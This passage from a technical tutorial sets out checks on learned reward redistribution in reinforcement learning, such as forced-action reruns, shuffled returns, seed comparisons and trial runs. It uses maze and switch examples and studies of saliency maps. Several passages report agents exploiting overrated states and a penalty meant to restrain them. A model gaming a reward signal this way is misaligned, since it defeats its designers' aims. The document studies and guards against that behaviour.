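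Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably lead to better policies. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels in the training situations, but further from it in the situations that the new policies reached.

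These networks learned rewards from preferences and had no compensation reward, so the results apply to RUDDER mainly when the agent learns only from immediate rewards.

#### Reward still to come

The third check adds up all the redistributed rewards that follow a state-action pair, including compensation, and averages the total over the held-out episodes that contain the pair. This average estimates the expected future reward κ, which should be zero. Ielanskyi and colleagues also start from the condition that κ is zero in their method for language models. Arjona-Medina and colleagues estimate κ to correct an agent's action values, so using it to accept or reject a redistribution is a small extension of their theory.

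In the maze, the average is +40 after the agent takes the key if the predictor ignores the key, and −15 after a wait that the predictor overrates by 15 points. Individual returns after the wait have a standard deviation of 49, so the −15 average is three standard errors from zero after about 96 episodes.

A stricter version averages each later reward separately. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that in an optimal redistribution, each of these averages is zero, not just their sum. Suppose the agent always waits after taking the key. From the moment it has the key, the overrated wait adds 15 points on average and the door takes 15 away. The sum is zero, but the separate averages show that the wait earns too much.

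The result depends on how the researcher groups the episodes. If the groups don't separate agents with the key from agents without it, the predictor that ignores the key passes, because its predictions are right on average. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Among 200 groups with no fault, an average of about nine will be more than two standard errors from zero by chance. Raising the limit to three standard errors reduces that average to about 0.5.

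Luck and later habits don't affect the result. The switch-and-key redistribution passes perfectly on the recorded episodes.

#### Steps that can't matter

In some environments, the designer knows that certain steps don't affect the return. In Trace-Back, no move after the second affects it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) uses a grid world with a button that turns a lamp on and off but earns no reward. A researcher can add a similar dummy feature to many simulators and measure how much redistributed reward it receives. Selvakumar's test for controlled features can suggest other steps to check.

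The rewards for these steps should average zero for each action, but individual rewards can be nonzero even with a perfect predictor, because they include the effects of luck, such as the delays in the watch-repair task. A nonzero average suggests a prediction error. If the average is zero but individual rewards are large in absolute value, that suggests luck or random errors.

The agent's later behavior can also affect this check. If its policy takes the key more often after pressing the useless button, pressing the button has a higher action value, and a correct predictor will reward it. This can't happen in Trace-Back, because no later action matters either. A predictor that passes on dummy steps may still fail on other steps, since designers tend to choose dummies that are easy to recognize.

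#### Several random seeds

The fifth check is to train several predictors on the same episodes, each with different random starting weights, and compare their rewards step by step. If each predictor's rewards consist of a shared part with variance V and an independent part with variance N, the correlation between two predictors is V/(V + N). At a correlation of 0.8, a fifth of the variance in a predictor's rewards comes from its starting weights. Averaging the rewards of five predictors would reduce that share to about 5%.

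Disagreement between fits can show that the returns don't determine the rewards. For example, two least-squares fits might split the same 30 points differently between the wait and the door.

Agreement among the predictors is weaker evidence. If the lamp and the key always go together in the training data, all the predictors may learn to rely on the lamp. In the switch example, all accurate predictors will favour green. Training each predictor on a different random sample of episodes can expose some coincidences in small datasets, but not one that holds in every episode.

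#### Shuffled returns

The sixth check randomly reassigns the returns among the episodes and trains a new predictor on them. On held-out episodes, the new predictor should do no better than one that always predicts the average return. If it does better, the test has a flaw, such as pieces of the same episode appearing in both the training set and the test set.

Shuffling the returns is also a useful test for RUDDER's training buffer, which is small enough that a network may be able to memorize it. If the network reaches the usual stopping point even when trained on shuffled returns, reaching it on the real returns is no evidence that the network has found the important events.

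Shuffling also shows how large a reward can get by chance. If the largest average reward for any step is higher with the real returns than in each of 19 shuffled runs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. Another check is to shuffle returns only among episodes of equal length. If this barely raises the error on held-out episodes, the predictor has learned little beyond how long an episode lasts.

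A predictor that relies on the lamp instead of the key passes all these versions, because shuffling also breaks the link between the lamp and the return.

### Forcing each action

In the intervention test, the researcher restores a saved state, forces one of the available actions and lets a continuation policy choose the rest. After many runs for each action, the researcher compares the difference in average return between actions with the difference in their redistributed reward. Using differences removes the offset that all actions in a state share. Zhang's study of language-model agents used similar reruns to test two other kinds of credit. Using reruns to test a return predictor follows directly from the definition of the ideal reward.

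In the switch example, the result depends on how often the continuation policy takes the key:

| Continuation policy | Average return after green | Average return after red | Green minus red | Standard deviation of a single return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy (key taken in 80% of runs after green, 20% after red) | 7 | 2 | +5 | 4 |
| Key taken half the time after either colour | 4 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
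| Key always taken | 9 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

Under the recorded policy, the test gives a difference of +5 between green and red, which matches the difference between the redistributed rewards of +2.5 and −2.5. The researcher might conclude that the redistribution is sound, although green is the worse choice. The results match because the test continues with the recorded policy, which takes the key more often after green. With a continuation policy that takes the key equally often after both colours, the difference is −1. In general, it is 10 × (p_green − p_red) − 1, where p_green and p_red are the probabilities of taking the key after each colour.

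#### How many runs it takes

If single returns have a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of 5 × √(2/n). With 13 runs per action, the standard error is 1.96, so the 6-point gap between the possible results of +5 and −1 is just over three standard errors.

It takes far more runs to show that green is worse than red at all. With 200 runs per action, the gap between −1 and 0 is two standard errors, so a test that requires a measured difference of two standard errors would detect the true difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 400 runs per action.

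Using the same random events for both actions can reduce these numbers. If a single random draw decides whether the agent takes the key in both runs of a pair, red is better by exactly 1 point in every pair, so one pair is enough. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, 20 pairs give the same precision as 200 independent runs per action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that sharing random events changes the variance of the estimate but not the quantity it measures.

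Even so, testing every step takes many runs. Trying two actions in each of 100 states takes 2,600 runs at 13 runs per action, or 40,000 at 200. The steps with the largest redistributed rewards are a good place to start, because mistakes there do the most harm. The sample should also include randomly chosen steps with little or no reward, since checking only the largest rewards would overlook steps that should have been rewarded but weren't.

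#### Choosing the continuation policy

Both results in the switch example are correct because they measure different things. Continuing with the recorded policy tests whether the reward matches the change in action value under that policy, while continuing with a policy that ignores the colour measures what the colour itself is worth. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats the continuation policy as part of the definition of credit, along with the alternative action, the time horizon and the way of scoring the outcome. It proposes a standard form, the CA-ID Card, on which researchers report these choices, how they restored the state and what result would refute their claim.

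Using random actions as the continuation policy can hide the value of actions that need skilled follow-up. Suppose an agent that moves at random after taking the key opens the door only 1% of the time. The key then adds 0.9 points to the expected return instead of 60, and this effect takes about 440 runs per action to reach two standard errors, compared with three runs under the recorded policy.

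A sensible compromise is to run the test twice. The first run uses the recorded policy to check the predictor. The second uses the best policy available so far, or a version of the recorded policy whose later choices don't depend on the tested action. If the two results have opposite signs, as they do for the switch, the reward depends on later behavior of the recorded policy that a better policy may not share.

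#### Restoring the state

The test is fair only if both actions start from the same situation, so a saved state must include everything that affects what happens next, such as hidden timers and the agent's own memory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends repeating runs that should be identical and measuring how much they differ. It calls this difference the replica noise floor, and credit smaller than it is meaningless. Matteson found that even feeding the same text back into a language model can change the result.

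If the environment can't return to a saved state, the agent can toss a coin to decide whether to take the tested action each time it reaches that state in a new episode. The random choice keeps the average returns with and without the action comparable, but the agent has to reach the state many times.

Recorded episodes can sometimes give an early estimate of an action's effect. In the switch example, the return is 9 with green and 10 with red when the agent takes the key, and −1 and 0 when it doesn't, so red is 1 point better in both groups. This comparison is valid only if nothing else influences both the choice of colour and the return, and if the tested action doesn't affect the event that defines the groups. In the maze, every agent that opens the door has the key, so comparing only episodes in which the door opens would hide the key's value.

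### Changing a feature of the state

Forced actions can show that a reward is wrong, but not why the prediction rose. To find out whether the predictor relies on the lamp or on the key, a researcher can turn on the lamp without giving the agent the key. The prediction should stay at 20. If it rises to 60, the predictor relies on the lamp. The researcher can also give the agent the key while the lamp is off, and the prediction should still rise.

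*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used this kind of test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain what an Atari agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

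They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game state in Toybox, a set of Atari games with adjustable settings:

- In Breakout, the agent seemed to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks, because the map highlighted a tunnel. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not consistently follow the tunnel.
- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing the displayed score made the agent play worse to varying degrees, while the map stayed almost the same.
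- Also in Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to attract more attention. In 1,000 recorded frames, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies had almost no effect either.

The tests covered agents in two games, not return predictors. They still apply to plots of redistributed reward, such as those for Bowling and Venture, because a plot can look plausible without showing what caused the prediction to rise. Based on the third test, the researcher can also save effort by leaving until later any feature that shows no relationship with the prediction in the recorded episodes, because that feature is unlikely to be the cause.

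#### Making a clean change

A researcher can change the feature in the image or in the game itself. Painting a lit lamp into the image changes the pixels but not the game, and a network may respond unpredictably to an image the game could never produce. Changing the game's state avoids this problem but can alter more than intended. For instance, moving the agent next to the lamp also changes its distance from the door. Atrey and colleagues call a change with such side effects a "fat-hand" intervention.

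They also warn that their method works poorly for repeated changes to agents with memory. The same concern applies to RUDDER's LSTM. If the lamp is on in only one frame, the frame differences show it turning on and then off. The lamp must therefore stay on in every later frame, and the network must process the altered episode from the beginning.

Conversely, changing a feature that should have no effect should not change the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies this principle to reward models for language models, whose scores should stay the same if only the length or style of an answer changes.

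#### Searching for the right situation

Both kinds of test require someone to suspect the lamp. Volodin and colleagues automate the search. Their program learns a causal model of a grid world, including links such as one from keys to opening chests. It then rewards an agent for creating situations that contradict a link, such as one where the supposed cause is high and its effect is low. The program adds this agent's episodes to the training data and fits the model again. In their tests, the added data produced better causal models than data from a random policy or a policy trained on the game's normal reward.

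They prove that random actions are enough if some model fits the environment perfectly and the data are unlimited. With noise, a model may rely on a feature that only coincides with the reward. Suppose the true cause is recorded wrongly 1% of the time, while a misleading feature fails only in a room that the agent reaches by picking the right one of two actions ten times in a row. A random agent reaches that room in roughly 0.1% of episodes, so the misleading feature predicts the reward better than the recorded cause does. In data from an agent that deliberately goes to the room, the recorded cause predicts it better.

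For return predictors, a similar search could reward an agent for reaching states where several predictors disagree, or where the prediction is high but the actual return is low. This is a proposal, and it would miss any coincidental correlation for which the agent finds no counterexample.

### A short trial run

The last check is to train a copy of the agent briefly on the redistributed rewards and score it only on the original reward. A second copy trains on the original reward for the same number of episodes. If resources allow, a third trains on the redistributed rewards shuffled within each episode, like the control in Kang and colleagues' study of social dialogue. If the third copy does as well as the first, the benefit didn't come from rewarding the right steps.

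During the trial, the researcher should record both the actual return and the last prediction before compensation. If the prediction rises while the return stays flat or falls, the agent has found situations that the predictor overrates. Tien and colleagues saw this pattern in all three robot tasks. The researcher can't detect the problem from the sum of the rewards after compensation, which always equals the return. If the agent learns from immediate rewards, the researcher should also compare its average immediate reward with the return.

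The number of training runs limits how small a drop in score the trial can detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, three runs per method give a standard error of 16% for the difference. A drop would then have to be about a third to reach two standard errors. Detecting a 20% drop by the same standard takes eight runs per method. Playing more test games with the same agents doesn't replace the extra runs, because much of the variation comes from training.

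A trial can also look successful when the redistribution is keeping the agent from doing better. In the switch example, the agent that learns to choose green doubles its average return, and only comparison with a control that reaches 10 shows that it could do better. If the lamp's hidden switch takes a long sequence of moves to reach, a short trial will probably end before any agent finds it.

### When to refit, blend or discard

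RUDDER's Atari version retrains its predictor after every 10,000 policy updates, or whenever a new sample enters the buffer. The buffer favours samples with large prediction errors, so the second trigger depends partly on those errors. The rules below are proposals for tying retraining decisions more closely to the checks.

If the totals don't match, the compensation reward or the code that splits the episodes needs fixing before any other result is worth interpreting.

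**The researcher should refit the redistribution when the policy has changed.** On the latest episodes, the average reward still to come after each state-action pair should stay near zero. In the switch example, it moves away from zero once the agent always takes the key. A reasonable trigger for refitting is a frequently visited pair whose average is more than three standard errors from zero. The new data must include actions the agent has almost stopped choosing. If the agent chooses red in one episode out of ten, collecting 13 red episodes takes about 130 episodes. After refitting, the researcher should recalculate the rewards of all stored episodes so that the agent doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new rewards.

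Keeping the agent close to familiar situations may not work as an alternative to refitting. When Tien and colleagues penalized the agent for leaving the training situations, performance became even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. They consider collecting new data during training more promising, though they tested it only preliminarily.

If the seeds disagree or the forced-action tests are too noisy to settle the question, the agent can learn from a weighted mixture of the original and redistributed advantages. RUDDER sets the weight with a quality score, but that score can't detect misplaced rewards. In the switch example, once the agent always takes the key, green is 1 point worse under the original reward but 5 points better under the old redistributed one. With a weight of w on the redistributed reward, green's lead is −(1 − w) + 5w = 6w − 1, so the mixture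 wrongly favours green whenever w exceeds one sixth. It would be safer to start with a low weight, raise it only after successful intervention tests, and reduce it to zero before training ends, so that the last stage of training uses only the original reward.

The agent should discard the redistributed rewards and go back to the original reward if a refitted predictor still ranks actions differently from the forced-action test under the current policy, or if the trial agent scores at least two standard errors below the control. It should also use the original reward if that reward arrives soon after the actions that earn it, because redistribution would then remove little delay and still risk adding spurious rewards.
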